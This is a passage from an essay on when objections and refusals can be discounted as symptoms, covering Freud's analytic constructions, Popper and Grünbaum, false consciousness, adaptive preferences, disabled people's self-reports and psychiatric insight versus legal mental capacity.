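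### Could the confirmations have failed to appear?

According to Freud, a patient seems untouched by a wrong construction and answers neither "yes" nor "no". If nothing further develops, the analyst should conclude that the construction was a mistake and eventually say so. This makes a construction falsifiable in principle, but the test works badly for a patient who objects. A patient who protests angrily at a false account of his childhood has reacted, so he resembles someone who has just heard the truth. Indifference would be better evidence against the account, but even that is inconclusive, because Freud allows that the reaction may come later and sets no deadline.

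"I've never thought of that" is weak evidence that an interpretation is correct, since most people would say it on hearing something new about themselves, true or false. The "jewagt" slip is stronger evidence because it is so specific, unless the patient came from somewhere like Berlin, where many people pronounce *g* as *j*.

Resemblances between a construction and later associations lose value the longer the analyst waits for one. Suppose that in any session a patient has a 20% chance of saying something that resembles a true construction, and a 10% chance of saying something that resembles a false one. After one session, a match has a likelihood ratio of 2. But Freud saw patients up to six times a week. Over 20 sessions, the chance of at least one match is 99% for a true construction and 88% for a false one:

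Likelihood ratio after 20 sessions = (1 − 0.8²⁰) / (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.99 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1

An analyst who also counted the sessions without a match could avoid this loss, but Freud doesn't suggest doing so.

The prediction about symptoms is the most testable, because Freud says what should happen if a construction is right and if it is wrong. Still, a false and hurtful story might also make a guilt-ridden patient worse. The analyst would also have to predict beforehand which patients a correct construction would make worse. Otherwise, the analyst could count either improvement or decline as confirmation.

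Freud admits that new memories often fail to appear. He says a correctly conducted analysis then produces "an assured conviction" that the construction is true, which has the same therapeutic effect as recovering the memory. So an analyst can keep a construction even without the best confirmation. Freud likens analysts to a servant in a farce who answers every question and objection by saying that future developments will make everything clear.

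### Popper's charge that the theory fits any behaviour

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known version of this complaint in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has achieved *sublimation*, the redirection of a drive towards something admirable. Alfred Adler, a former colleague of Freud's who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, could say that both men needed to prove their courage. Popper concluded that a theory gains no support from fitting what someone did if it would have fitted whatever they did.

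Popper invented these cases, so they show only what analysts could say. *The Epistemic Predicament of a Pseudoscience* (Boudry and Buekens, 2011) gives examples from Freud's own work. One of his patients dreamed that she had to spend a holiday with a mother-in-law she despised, which seemed to contradict his claim that every dream fulfils a wish. Freud replied that the dream had fulfilled her wish for him to be wrong. When a patient's dreams seemed to confirm his ideas, he could attribute this to compliance with the analyst. He took a boy's affection for his mother as a sign of incestuous desire, and coldness towards her as a reaction against the same desire.

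Freud also explained his critics' objections as psychological resistance. According to Buekens and Boudry's *Freud's unintended institutional facts*, this was the best reply he could offer when several of them, including Adler, Carl Jung and his former friend Wilhelm Fliess, complained that his method confirmed itself. He had even less evidence of resistance in his critics than in his patients, whose associations he had followed for months.

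### Grünbaum on testing and suggestion

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum thought that Popper had overlooked the real weakness of psychoanalysis and was wrong to call it untestable. In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), he argued that many of Freud's claims can be tested. For example, Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexual desire. If Freud was right, paranoia should become rarer as societies become more tolerant of homosexuality, which researchers could check.

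Grünbaum also pointed out that Freud recognised some results as threats to his theory. In 1915 Freud described a woman who believed that a man was persecuting her. He saw that the case might refute his theory, which required a persecutor of her own sex. At a second interview he heard about an older woman at her workplace and decided that this woman had been the original persecutor, which removed the conflict with his theory.

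Grünbaum found a better defence in Freud's lectures of 1916–17, where Freud said that patients overcome their conflicts only if the ideas the analyst gives them "tally with what is real" in them. Grünbaum called this the *tally argument* and set it out roughly as follows:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neuroses.
2. Patients need this insight for a lasting cure.
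3. Therefore, if analysis has lastingly cured a patient, the patient gained correct insight from it.

If the premises were true, an analyst wouldn't have to rely on a patient's "yes" or "no". The analyst could also answer the suspicion that patients just absorb their analysts' opinions, because an analyst could talk a patient into a false interpretation but could not cure anyone with it.

Grünbaum rejected the second premise because people recover from neuroses with other treatments or with none, and by 1926 Freud had accepted that some recover on their own. If firm conviction heals as well as a recovered memory does, as Freud proposed in the 1937 paper, then a false construction might also heal a patient who believed it. Freud would have answered that a correctly conducted analysis doesn't produce false convictions, but he was relying on the cures as evidence of that.

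Grünbaum thought that without the tally argument, nothing protected clinical evidence from suggestion. An analyst's questions and signs of interest can steer what a patient says next, and the analyst decides when a chain of associations has gone far enough. Freud thought people had "enormously exaggerated" the danger, and asserted that he had never led a patient astray this way. But Boudry and Buekens quote the analyst Judd Marmor, who wrote in 1962 that the patients of each school produce exactly the data that support their analysts' theories. In a 2003 talk, another analyst, Murray Meisels, recalled Michael Balint's remark that Freudians' patients dreamed about sex, while those of Melanie Klein's followers dreamed about feeding. Patients may partly choose analysts who suit them, and analysts may notice what they expect to hear, but neither explanation makes the reports more reliable. Grünbaum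 concluded that the main tests would have to take place outside the consulting room.

Suggestion is also a reason to reverse Freud's ranking of the two answers. Patients often want their analyst's approval, which pushes them towards agreement. An objection made despite this pressure is harder to attribute to suggestion than a "yes", so in this respect it is better evidence.

### Cioffi on how defenders argue

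The philosopher Frank Cioffi thought the fault lay in how Freud and his defenders argued. He cared less about whether an observation could refute the theory in principle than about whether they would ever accept one as a refutation. In one of his examples, which Boudry and Buekens retell, Freud claimed that neurosis develops when perverse desires remain unsatisfied. Some patients acted on such desires and were neurotic anyway. Freud said that their symptoms expressed a repressed aversion to what they were doing, and he did not count these cases against his claim.

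Grünbaum also disapproved of such rescues but blamed them on individual analysts, and thought critics could test the theory separately. Cioffi replied that there was no agreed statement of the theory, so nobody could tell whether a new explanation changed it or merely clarified it. Boudry and Buekens side with Cioffi. They add that the theory itself encourages these rescues, because if the unconscious is a kind of trickster, it's natural to hear criticism as one of its tricks.

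I would make little of this difference from the patient's side, because the objection goes unheard either way.

Where the trouble lies matters more to an analyst who wants to do better. If it lies in how people argue, analysts can keep the idea of resistance, as long as they say in advance what would make them withdraw an interpretation.

### Patients who correct their analysts

Later analysts handled resistance differently, though not always in the patient's favour. Anna Freud, Sigmund's daughter, argued in 1936 that analysts should study how patients defend themselves as closely as what they are hiding. This made resistance something to understand rather than overcome, but the analyst still decided what counted as resistance. Others changed the basic rule that patients should say whatever comes to mind, in some cases to make it less authoritarian (reviewed in Jacobson, 2006).

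Heinz Kohut, an Austrian-born analyst in Chicago, changed both his technique and his theory after treating a woman he called Miss F. She was content when he summarised what she had told him, but if he went even slightly beyond it, she became furious and accused him of wrecking the analysis. At first Kohut took this for resistance and kept interpreting it. Her tone of complete conviction eventually persuaded him that he had misunderstood what she needed. He still traced her anger to her childhood, in which he thought she had lacked an attentive listener, and he accepted her protest partly because he had found a new explanation for it.

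In the early 1980s, the American analysts Merton Gill and Irwin Hoffman argued that patients' reactions to an analyst often have a plausible basis in what the analyst has done. A patient who complains that the analyst is bored may be repeating an old experience with a parent, but may also have noticed boredom that the analyst hasn't. Gill advised analysts to consider what in their own behaviour could have prompted a reaction before explaining it by the patient's past. The patient may still be avoiding something painful, and an analyst who dropped every unwelcome interpretation would not help the patient face it.

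## False consciousness and adaptive preferences

Psychoanalysts who suspect resistance have usually listened to the patient for months, but social theorists have passed a similar judgment on millions of people they never met, often because those people didn't object. In 1832 the English radical William Benbow asked how any power could keep the people in their condition if they understood their true interests. He answered that they didn't know their own worth and power, and that superstition and prejudice kept them from finding out. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, argues that this puzzle gave rise to the theory that false beliefs keep the oppressed obedient.

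*False consciousness* is a Marxist term for beliefs that hide people's own interests from them and that theorists attribute to their social position. An *adaptive preference*, a term philosophers took up in the 1980s, is a preference someone formed by adjusting to a lack of options or to unjust conditions. Both ideas give observers a reason to doubt people who say they are content, and some observers also doubt them when they refuse help.

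### From Engels to Marcuse

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, used the phrase "false consciousness" in a letter of July 1893, *Engels to Franz Mehring*, applying it to thinkers, not workers. He wrote that a theologian or an economist believes his ideas come only from earlier ideas and doesn't know his real motives. Economists who saw free trade as a newly discovered truth, he argued, would have to suppose that Richard the Lionheart could have spared Europe five hundred years of misery by introducing it instead of going on crusade. Marx never worked out a theory of ideology. Baumann (2025), in *Marx and the missing theory of ideology*, finds elements of three different accounts in his writings, only one of which is false consciousness.

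The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács applied the idea to whole classes. In *Class Consciousness*, Lukács (1920) defined the consciousness of a class as the thoughts and feelings its members *would* have if they could fully assess their situation and the interests arising from it. He called this "imputed" consciousness and said that it was neither the sum nor the average of what the members actually think. He didn't dismiss their actual thoughts as mere error, since a false belief could make sense from where a person stood. But a poll of workers could not have proved him wrong about their imputed consciousness, because he had defined it without reference to their opinions. He also explained bourgeois opposition, arguing that the bourgeoisie could not accept the correct theory of economic crises without giving up its own standpoint. In a 1967 preface, Lukács conceded that, as he had presented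 it, only a miracle could turn imputed consciousness into revolutionary action.

By the 1960s many workers in rich countries owned cars and televisions and seemed satisfied. In *One-Dimensional Man*, the German-American Frankfurt School philosopher Marcuse (1964) called such satisfaction "euphoria in unhappiness". He counted most wishes to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements recommend as false needs, which powerful interests impose on people. He wrote that individuals must decide for themselves which needs are true, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer". Until then, no tribunal could rightly decide for them either. Although Marcuse treated other people's contentment as a symptom, he also noticed that refusing to go along with such a comfortable society looks neurotic, so others could mistake a critic's protest for a symptom.

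### Testing a claim about someone's interests

The reasoning behind a charge of false consciousness usually runs as follows:

1. A theorist says that something is in a group's interest.
2. Members of the group deny it or show no sign of wanting it.
3. The theorist explains the denial by their social position.
4. The theorist concludes that the denial is no reason to give up the original claim.

As with the bank balance in Lewis's example, the claim has to be assessed first, so the theorist needs independent grounds for saying what the group's interest is. Without them the argument is self-sealing, because the theorist would have taken agreement to confirm the claim about interests and takes disagreement to confirm that society has distorted people's beliefs.

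The British political theorist Steven Lukes tried to supply such grounds in *Power* (1974, enlarged in 2005). When the book first appeared, political scientists were looking for power in open disputes or in the ways leaders kept complaints off the agenda. Lukes argued that the powerful can also prevent people from having complaints at all by shaping what they believe and want. He called this the third dimension of power. A researcher who claims to have found it must show that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and how the powerful prevented this.

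Lukes's clearest example comes from Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution in two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against pollution in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, waited until 1962. The company seldom intervened, because its reputation for power was enough to keep people quiet. We can safely assume that Gary's residents would rather not have been poisoned. If East Chicago had been just as slow to act, Crenson's explanation would have lost much of its support. Lukes adds that the example works only if cleaning the air would not have led to job losses, since otherwise the residents' silence might have been a reasonable choice.

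It is harder to show that people would reject a whole social order. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger objected that when people don't pursue the interests a theory ascribes to them, either power has stopped them or the theory is wrong, and observers cannot tell which. Lukes suggested watching what people do when control weakens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they see a way out. Under the Indian caste system, which can look like a consensus, lower castes often rose in rank by adopting Brahmin customs that the rules denied them. This may only show that they accepted the ranking and wanted a better place in it. The mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality, are better evidence that they did not accept the ranking. Lukes conceded that such evidence is never conclusive, but it can also count against the theory if people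 keep a belief after the pressure to hold it has gone.

### Who decides that people are free?

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three complaints that a critic of ideology can make about a belief: that it is false or unsupported, that it helps to maintain domination, and that it has a discreditable origin. The complaint about origins has some force, despite its resemblance to the genetic fallacy, if believers would give up the belief on learning where it came from. *Ideal Speech*, a review in the London Review of Books, cites Nietzsche's criticism of Christianity as a possible, and rare, success of this kind, because he traced the religion to hatred, envy and resentment, which Christians also condemn. The review adds that critics who object to a belief because it supports repression need a theory of which repression is illegitimate.

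*Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes Geuss's requirement that a critical theory include the conditions that would confirm or falsify it. According to Geuss, the theorist has to show that people are deluded and unfree, and that they could become free by understanding this. Once free, they would also have to agree that the theory had described them correctly. If free and well-informed people still rejected the theory, it would be wrong.

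A theorist can evade this test by saying that anyone who still disagrees is not yet free. Lukes wrote that people must identify their real interests for themselves, independently of those who have power over them, for instance through democratic participation. The sociologist Ted Benton replied that the observer still chooses which conditions count as independence. He asked how anyone would know that enough of the old power had gone, or that no new power had replaced it. Lukes later cited women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped respecting traditions of deference. He accepted that this evidence is compelling only if nobody else was putting pressure on the women.

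Benton's objection is serious, but a judge can partly meet it by defining freedom without referring to what a free person would believe. A woman might count as free if she owns property, can leave the group, has heard both sides and can speak in private. If "free" means that she no longer believes what her husband wants her to, the judge has decided the result in advance.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had already described the political danger in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". If freedom means being one's own master, people may come to divide a person into a rational "real self" that ought to rule and a lower self that ought to obey. Others can then claim to speak for the real self, and may even identify it with a class, a church or a state. Berlin accepted that coercing people might sometimes do them good that they are too blind to see. He objected to the further claim that,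 because their real selves have consented, they are not being coerced. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if they were something they are not with what they actually choose.

An open paternalist admits to overriding someone and has to justify it, whereas someone who claims that the person's real self consents denies that there was any objection to override. Berlin's criticism of that claim doesn't apply to every claim about unrecognised interests. Lukes could say that Gary's residents would have benefited from clean air without saying that their real selves had chosen it.

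### People who submit without being deceived

Even people who see their situation clearly may put up with it. In *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, Rosen compares them to hostages facing a lone gunman. They may all know that together they could overpower him, but they have no way to coordinate. An observer would be wrong to infer that they accept his authority.

Rosen also disputes the claim that societies produce the false beliefs they need to survive. As he describes the usual argument, contemporary societies are capitalist, and therefore exploitative and oppressive, yet their members accept them. The argument concludes that the members must suffer from false consciousness and that their societies must have produced it. Rosen doubts both conclusions. The hostages illustrate the problem with the first, since people can go along with an arrangement for other reasons. The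 second lacks a mechanism. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves, since natural selection explains how the benefit shaped the species. Rosen knows of no comparable process by which a society's need for obedience creates obedient beliefs.

Marxists often reply that the rulers control the schools and the press. But they also say that people's ideas generally follow their interests, and Rosen asks why this should hold for the rulers and not for everyone else. Kogelmann, in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, also rejects the Marxists' reply and suggests that the ruling class's ideology spreads because believing it is good for the oppressed. If so, someone who resists enlightenment may have a sound reason, because she would lose something by giving up the belief. Rosen doesn't reject the notion of false consciousness altogether.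 He thinks an outsider can know better than the people concerned, much as we can see our own past mistakes, but that the outsider has to justify the claim to know better.

The political scientist James Scott collected evidence that apparent consent is often an act. *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) has an Ethiopian proverb as an epigraph: "When the great lord passes, the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." Slaves, serfs and untouchables deferred to their masters in public but criticised them in slave quarters and taverns, or disguised the criticism in songs and folktales. Scott rejected the theory that such people believed in their masters' values, and the weaker theory that they thought nothing could change. Slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful.

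Lukes answered that Scott had drawn his evidence mainly from openly coercive societies, where sincere consent is least likely. He also complained that Scott interpreted deference as a tactic even where nobody knew what people had said in private. That reading could become self-sealing in the opposite direction, because if all praise is pretence, nothing a serf said could show that he accepted his position. Lukes thought that sincere and feigned consent could coexist in the same person. Private conversation is better evidence than public behaviour, since a serf who defended his lord among friends, with nothing to gain by it, was probably sincere.

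### Surveys of system justification

Psychologists have used surveys to test part of this dispute. In 1994 John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed *system justification theory*, which holds that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair, sometimes at their own expense. Jost and three colleagues tested its boldest version in 2003. They reasoned that disadvantaged people feel the most discomfort about living under a system that harms them, and so have the greatest need to believe in it. In American national surveys, low-income respondents were more likely than high-income ones to say that large pay differences are necessary to encourage effort. Low-income Latinos were also more likely than richer Latinos to trust government officials.

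Mark Brandt's "Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?" (2013) tested the prediction on a much larger sample of 151,794 people from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. The average effect was usually practically zero or the opposite of the prediction, with people of higher status seeing the system as more legitimate. Brandt also found at best weak evidence that the predicted pattern depended on a society's inequality or civil liberties, as the theory suggested it would.

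Jost replied that general questions about trust in government and confidence in institutions are poor measures of system justification. He also argued that the theory doesn't depend on the bold prediction, which should hold only under certain conditions, such as when people aren't thinking about their own or their group's interests. The complaint about measurement has some merit, but the 2003 study relied on similar survey questions. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears offered another explanation for why disadvantaged people sometimes support the system. They proposed that these people hope their group will rise within it, which would make their support a strategy for pursuing their interests.

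Later results have mostly gone against the bold prediction. In a 2020 study of 12,788 people in 30 countries, Brandt and colleagues found that those who placed themselves higher in society again tended to see it as more legitimate. None of the eight other factors they examined reversed the relationship. In a Chinese study published the same year, Li and colleagues found that people with less income and education justified the system more, but people who *felt* they had low status justified it less.

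System justification theorists can still say that some disadvantaged people defend arrangements that harm them. That is probably true, but it is a much weaker claim, and a survey of attitudes cannot show whether the arrangements harm them. If disadvantage usually made people defend the system, there would be some reason to discount their defence of it. But Brandt's results suggest that worse-off people find fault with it more often, as they would if their objections reflected their circumstances.

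### The fox and the grapes

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster studied how individuals come to want less. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) he used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. As Lukes explains, Elster thought this kind of change happens without the person's awareness. He distinguished it from learning by experience and from the deliberate training of desires that Stoics and Buddhists recommend. A hermit and a frustrated shopper might both want few possessions, but for different reasons. For Elster, whether a preference is adaptive depends on how it was formed, not on what the person prefers.

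Nobody can watch a preference form, but Elster's distinctions suggest some signs of whether it is adaptive. The fox's dislike of the grapes was probably adaptive if he wants them again as soon as he can reach them, but if he has tasted them and still refuses, he has probably learned something about them. Elster also argued that people who are free either to do something or not to do it can't want to do it merely because they have no alternative. Disparaging what one can't have, as the fox does, is another sign of an adaptive preference, whereas Elster associated coming to value what one has more highly with deliberate training. None of these signs is conclusive, because a habit formed when people had no alternative may persist after they gain one.

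The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to criticise measures of welfare that rely on how satisfied people say they are. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a survey asked widows and widowers about their health. 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers. Sen had independent evidence that women were significantly more deprived in health and nutrition, so he didn't have to infer this from how little they complained. He took the widows' answers as a sign that they had quietly accepted their deprivation.

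Scott's explanation may fit these figures too. A widow who depended on her relatives might have thought it unwise to complain to an official. Medical examinations of the same women would have shown whether their answers were wrong, and private interviews might have shown whether the women believed what they had said.

Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, judges preferences mainly by their content. *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten central capabilities that she thinks any decent society should secure for everyone. They include bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. She describes an Indian woman who carried heavy loads at a brick kiln and thought it normal that women there could never learn the skills or get the promotions open to men. Nussbaum considers this arrangement unjust even if the woman had no complaint.

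Nussbaum's list of capabilities has to be defended by moral argument, since psychological evidence can't confirm or refute it. But she wants governments to secure the *capability* and leave adults free not to use it. Someone who is fasting, unlike someone who is starving, can choose to eat. Opening the skilled jobs at the kiln to women wouldn't require anyone to decide that this woman's judgment was impaired, and she could still turn them down.

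### Reasonable adaptation

Everyone adjusts to limits, often wisely. Donald Bruckner's "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) argues that many preferences that philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. A runner with a ruined knee may come to love swimming only because she can no longer run, but that is no reason to distrust her love of it. Bruckner's test relies on the person's own appraisal of the preference, which gives her considerable authority. It may miss the hardest cases, though, because someone who has adapted deeply may also have adapted the standards she judges her preferences by.

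Uma Narayan's essay "Minds of Their Own" (2002) criticises Western writers who see women in other cultures either as prisoners of patriarchy, who submit only because they must, or as its dupes, who accept it completely. Narayan discusses women of the Sufi Pirzada community in Delhi who veiled and lived in seclusion. They disliked the discomfort of the veil and the limits on their education and movement. But they valued the modesty and respectability that came with these practices, and knew what they would lose by giving them up. Narayan describes them as bargaining with patriarchy, because they had to accept or reject the benefits and restrictions together.

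Choosing the bundle doesn't show that a woman wants everything in it, nor does it prove that she was indoctrinated. Sometimes people can test what she wants by separating the parts. If girls could go to college without losing their standing in the community and still didn't want to go, that would be better evidence of what they wanted than what they did under the old terms.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that outsiders who do development work should talk to a person whose preference they suspect is adaptive. She calls a preference *inappropriately adaptive* if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, was formed under conditions that don't favour flourishing, and is likely to change once the person has scrutinised it and lived under better conditions. She doesn't assume that people with these preferences lack autonomy or think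 badly of themselves. They may have made the best of poor options, or adapted in one part of life but not in others.

Suppose a development worker meets a woman who eats less so that her husband and sons can have more. She may believe she deserves less, but she may also not know how much food she needs, or may be relying on her sons to support her in old age. Each explanation calls for a different kind of help, and only she can say which is right. Khader therefore treats suspicion as a reason to begin deliberating with her rather than to overrule her.

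Khader's account includes the prediction that the woman's preference would change if her conditions improved. If she has enough food, knows about nutrition, has talked the matter over and still prefers to eat less, that prediction was wrong. It would help to agree beforehand on how long to wait, because otherwise an outsider could always say that conditions had not yet improved enough. Her preference might still be bad for her, but the outsider would need to argue that directly.

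### When contentment and refusal both count as adaptation

These theories start from doubt about people's contentment, and that doubt can be reasonable. Suppose that half of 1,000 people live in bad conditions. Of those living well, 90% say they are content, and so do 80% of those living badly, because most of them have adapted. Then 400 of the 850 contented people, or 47%, live in bad conditions, compared with 50% of everyone. Their contentment is very weak evidence that their conditions are good. Of the 150 who complain, 100, or 67%, live in bad conditions. Their rare complaints deserve more attention when people have adapted more thoroughly.

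It is a mistake to treat people's contentment as positive evidence that they are living badly, and a worse one to attribute their refusal of help to adaptation as well. If accepting help is treated as evidence that a person needed it, and refusing as evidence of how deeply she has adapted, she has no way to show that she was living well.

People also often have reasons for refusing that adaptation doesn't explain. Suppose a woman says she is happy in a job where the manager shouts at her, and an adviser suspects that she has never been treated better. The adviser finds her another job, and she turns it down because the last bus leaves before the shift ends. Adaptation might explain why she tolerates the shouting, but it gives the adviser no reason to doubt what she says about the bus. To discount her refusal, the adviser would need separate evidence that she was wrong about the bus, or that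 it wasn't her real reason.

### Disabled people who say they live well

Many disabled people say that their lives are good, to the surprise of people who aren't disabled. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for a 1999 study, and 54.3% of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 whose answers they could use, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Only 91 of the 168 people they approached replied, so happy people may have been overrepresented.

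One common explanation for disabled people's satisfaction with their lives is that they have adapted to a misfortune. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who is herself disabled, rejects this as a general reason to discount what they say. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that being physically disabled doesn't by itself make a person worse off, although it can make some things harder and society often makes it worse. People who call disabled people's satisfaction adaptive usually assume that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute, and disabled people's testimony is some of the best evidence about it.

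Barnes compares the case with that of gay people. Someone who grew up in a hostile society might say that she is glad to be gay, and a critic could explain this as adaptation to a condition she can't change. Most people would now reject the explanation, because they no longer assume that being gay is a misfortune. The reasoning is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself show that disability is one. Barnes doesn't claim that disabled people can never be wrong about their lives. A particular person may have adapted to something harmful, but a judge needs evidence beyond the fact that she is disabled and content. (The next section takes up the broader charge that such discounting wrongs people as sources of knowledge.)

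Some versions of the adaptation claim can be tested, such as the claim that disabled or ill people say they are happy only because they have lowered their standards for a good life. In a 2005 study, Jason Riis and colleagues examined something close to this by asking 49 dialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people to record their moods repeatedly for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy participants, who had expected life on dialysis to be much worse. Momentary mood reports depend less on a person's standards for a whole life, though the patients might still have rated their moods by a lower standard.

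A 2006 study by Dylan Smith and colleagues comes closer to Elster's test of making the grapes reachable again. They compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. The current patients may have adapted, and the adaptation may have disappeared in the former patients once they no longer needed it. But the former patients may have remembered mainly the first difficult months, and Smith and colleagues raised the possibility of faulty memory in their title. Trusting the former patients over the current ones therefore requires a reason to think that hindsight is more accurate.

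## Lack of insight and the legal test of mental capacity

A theorist who thinks that workers suffer from false consciousness can usually only try to persuade them, but in most countries psychiatrists can legally detain some patients who refuse treatment and treat them anyway. Doctors who do this often write that the patient "lacks insight". *Insight* means a patient's awareness of being ill, but many definitions also include accepting the need for treatment, so under those definitions refusing a drug counts as a symptom.

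Courts in England and Wales often have to decide whether a patient has *decision-making capacity*, which is different from insight. Capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision, and it depends on what the person can understand, retain, weigh and communicate. People with capacity may refuse treatment for bad reasons or for none, although the Mental Health Act 1983 lets doctors treat detained patients for mental disorder even if they have capacity. Others may decide for people who lack capacity, so it matters a great deal whether a doctor's finding about insight can settle whether a patient has capacity.

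### How refusing treatment came to count as a symptom

In 1934 the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis defined insight as a "correct attitude" to a morbid change in oneself. The definition doesn't mention treatment, but it requires someone to decide which attitude is correct. In *Dangerous Liaisons* (2016), the legal scholar Paula Case objects that Lewis took the psychiatrist's diagnosis for granted, which meant a patient who disputed it could only be mistaken.

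In 1990 the psychiatrist Anthony David divided insight into three overlapping parts. Patients with full insight recognise that they have a mental illness, can relabel experiences such as hearing voices as symptoms, and comply with treatment. The first two parts don't guarantee the third, since a patient may agree that she has schizophrenia and that the voices aren't real, and still refuse a drug because it leaves her too drowsy to work. On a scale that adds the parts together, her refusal lowers her score for insight.

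*That proves you mad, because you know it not*, by the sociologist Neil Gong (2017), explains why researchers became so interested in compliance. By the 1970s American states had discharged many patients from asylums and given them new rights to refuse treatment. Antipsychotic drugs could keep patients well after discharge, but only if they took them. In 1976 Van Putten and colleagues suggested that some patients refused because they wanted to be "crazy". The researchers described a young man who believed he was a successful aeronautical engineer until his injections began to work. He then spoke of his loneliness and how little he had achieved, demanded to leave, and came back for only one more injection.

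This explanation still gave the patient a motive. In the 1990s researchers replaced it with a neurological explanation, and measured the supposed impairment with new questionnaires. One scale, published in 1990, rates patients as "unaware" if they believe that medication has not reduced their symptoms, unless the interviewer decides that the question doesn't apply. Yet *Antipsychotic Discontinuation through the Lens of Epistemic Injustice* (Speyer, Eplov and Roe, 2024) reports that about a fifth of patients get no relief from antipsychotics. An interviewer using the scale could rate one of these patients as unaware for accurately saying that the medication hadn't helped.

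Wanting to stop the drugs is also too common to be strong evidence of poor insight. Speyer and colleagues report that about 90% of people with schizophrenia try to stop within the first few years. Suppose half of them have poor insight, and all of that half try to stop. Then 80% of those with good insight must try too, so an attempt is only 1.25 times as likely in someone with poor insight. Stopping is often risky, since the drugs cut the average risk of relapse in the first year from about 64% to 27%. But about 36% of people who go without the drugs don't relapse that year, and someone who has had severe side effects may reasonably want to find out whether she is one of them.

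### The case for the concept

Some people whose left side is paralysed by a stroke insist that nothing is wrong with it. Neurologists call this unawareness *anosognosia*, and many psychiatrists now think that people with schizophrenia have something similar. A neurologist rejected the comparison in 1974, but by 2000 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual suggested it. Brain scans and cognitive tests offer some support, although researchers disagree about which part of the brain is responsible, according to Case. Patients who gain insight into a psychosis are also at greater risk of depression and suicidal thoughts, which is evidence for the older idea that unawareness protects people from a painful truth.

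The comparison with stroke can mislead people about what a denial proves. At his trial, Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", refused to let his lawyers argue that he was insane. Gong recounts that they told the judge he had anosognosia, which turned his denial of mental illness into confirmation of it. A doctor can diagnose anosognosia after a stroke because the paralysis is visible whatever the patient says. Without similar evidence of psychosis, a denial can't show that someone is ill, because a healthy person would also deny it.

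Often there is evidence of impaired judgment besides the objection itself. In *Insight into "Insight"*, published in his newsletter Psychiatry at the Margins, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab recalls a court hearing over forced medication. The patient wanted the judge to hear his side, so the judge asked about his involvement with the CIA, and his answer made it obvious to everyone in the room that he was delusional. Aftab has also met delusional patients who denied having diabetes or HIV despite clear test results, so their denial wasn't a philosophical objection to psychiatric diagnosis.

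Aftab argues that insight in psychosis should mean being aware that one's experiences no longer match the world as everyone else finds it. It should not require agreeing with a doctor, knowing what causes mental illness or accepting a diagnostic label. Someone who calls this a spiritual crisis may have as much insight as someone who calls it a chemical imbalance. This definition is better because relatives and judges can check whether it applies. But Aftab's summary adds "a sensible attitude towards the care this entails", and a doctor could easily decide that only one attitude is sensible.

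### The Maudsley study

The best evidence that insight bears on capacity comes from *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients* (Owen, David and colleagues, 2009), a study of 200 people interviewed soon after admission to the Maudsley Hospital in London. The researchers judged capacity with the help of a structured interview, in which they explained the proposed treatment and its risks and assessed how well the patient understood, appreciated and reasoned about this information. They measured insight on a 28-point scale based on David's three parts of insight. The 115 patients who lacked capacity scored 9.8 on average, and the 85 who had it scored 23.2. Differences in overall symptom severity did not explain the gap.

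Among the 93 patients with psychotic disorders, insight distinguished those with capacity from those without it better than any other clinical measure. With the cutoff at the midpoint of the scale, 87% of the patients who lacked capacity had low scores, compared with 17% of those who had capacity. A low score therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 5, which makes it fairly strong evidence of incapacity. But the probability that a patient with a low score lacks capacity also depends on how common incapacity is in the group. About 74% of these patients lacked capacity, so a low score raised the probability to roughly 94%. If the scale worked equally well in a clinic where only 10% lacked capacity, a low score would raise the probability to 36%, and most patients with poor insight would be able to decide for themselves.

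Insight appeared to separate patients with capacity from those without it even more sharply in bipolar disorder, but that group was small and lopsided. Of the 23 patients in a manic episode, 22 lacked capacity, while 5 of the 6 in a depressive episode had it. Elated mood separated patients with and without capacity almost as well as insight did, so the insight scale may largely have been distinguishing mania from depression.

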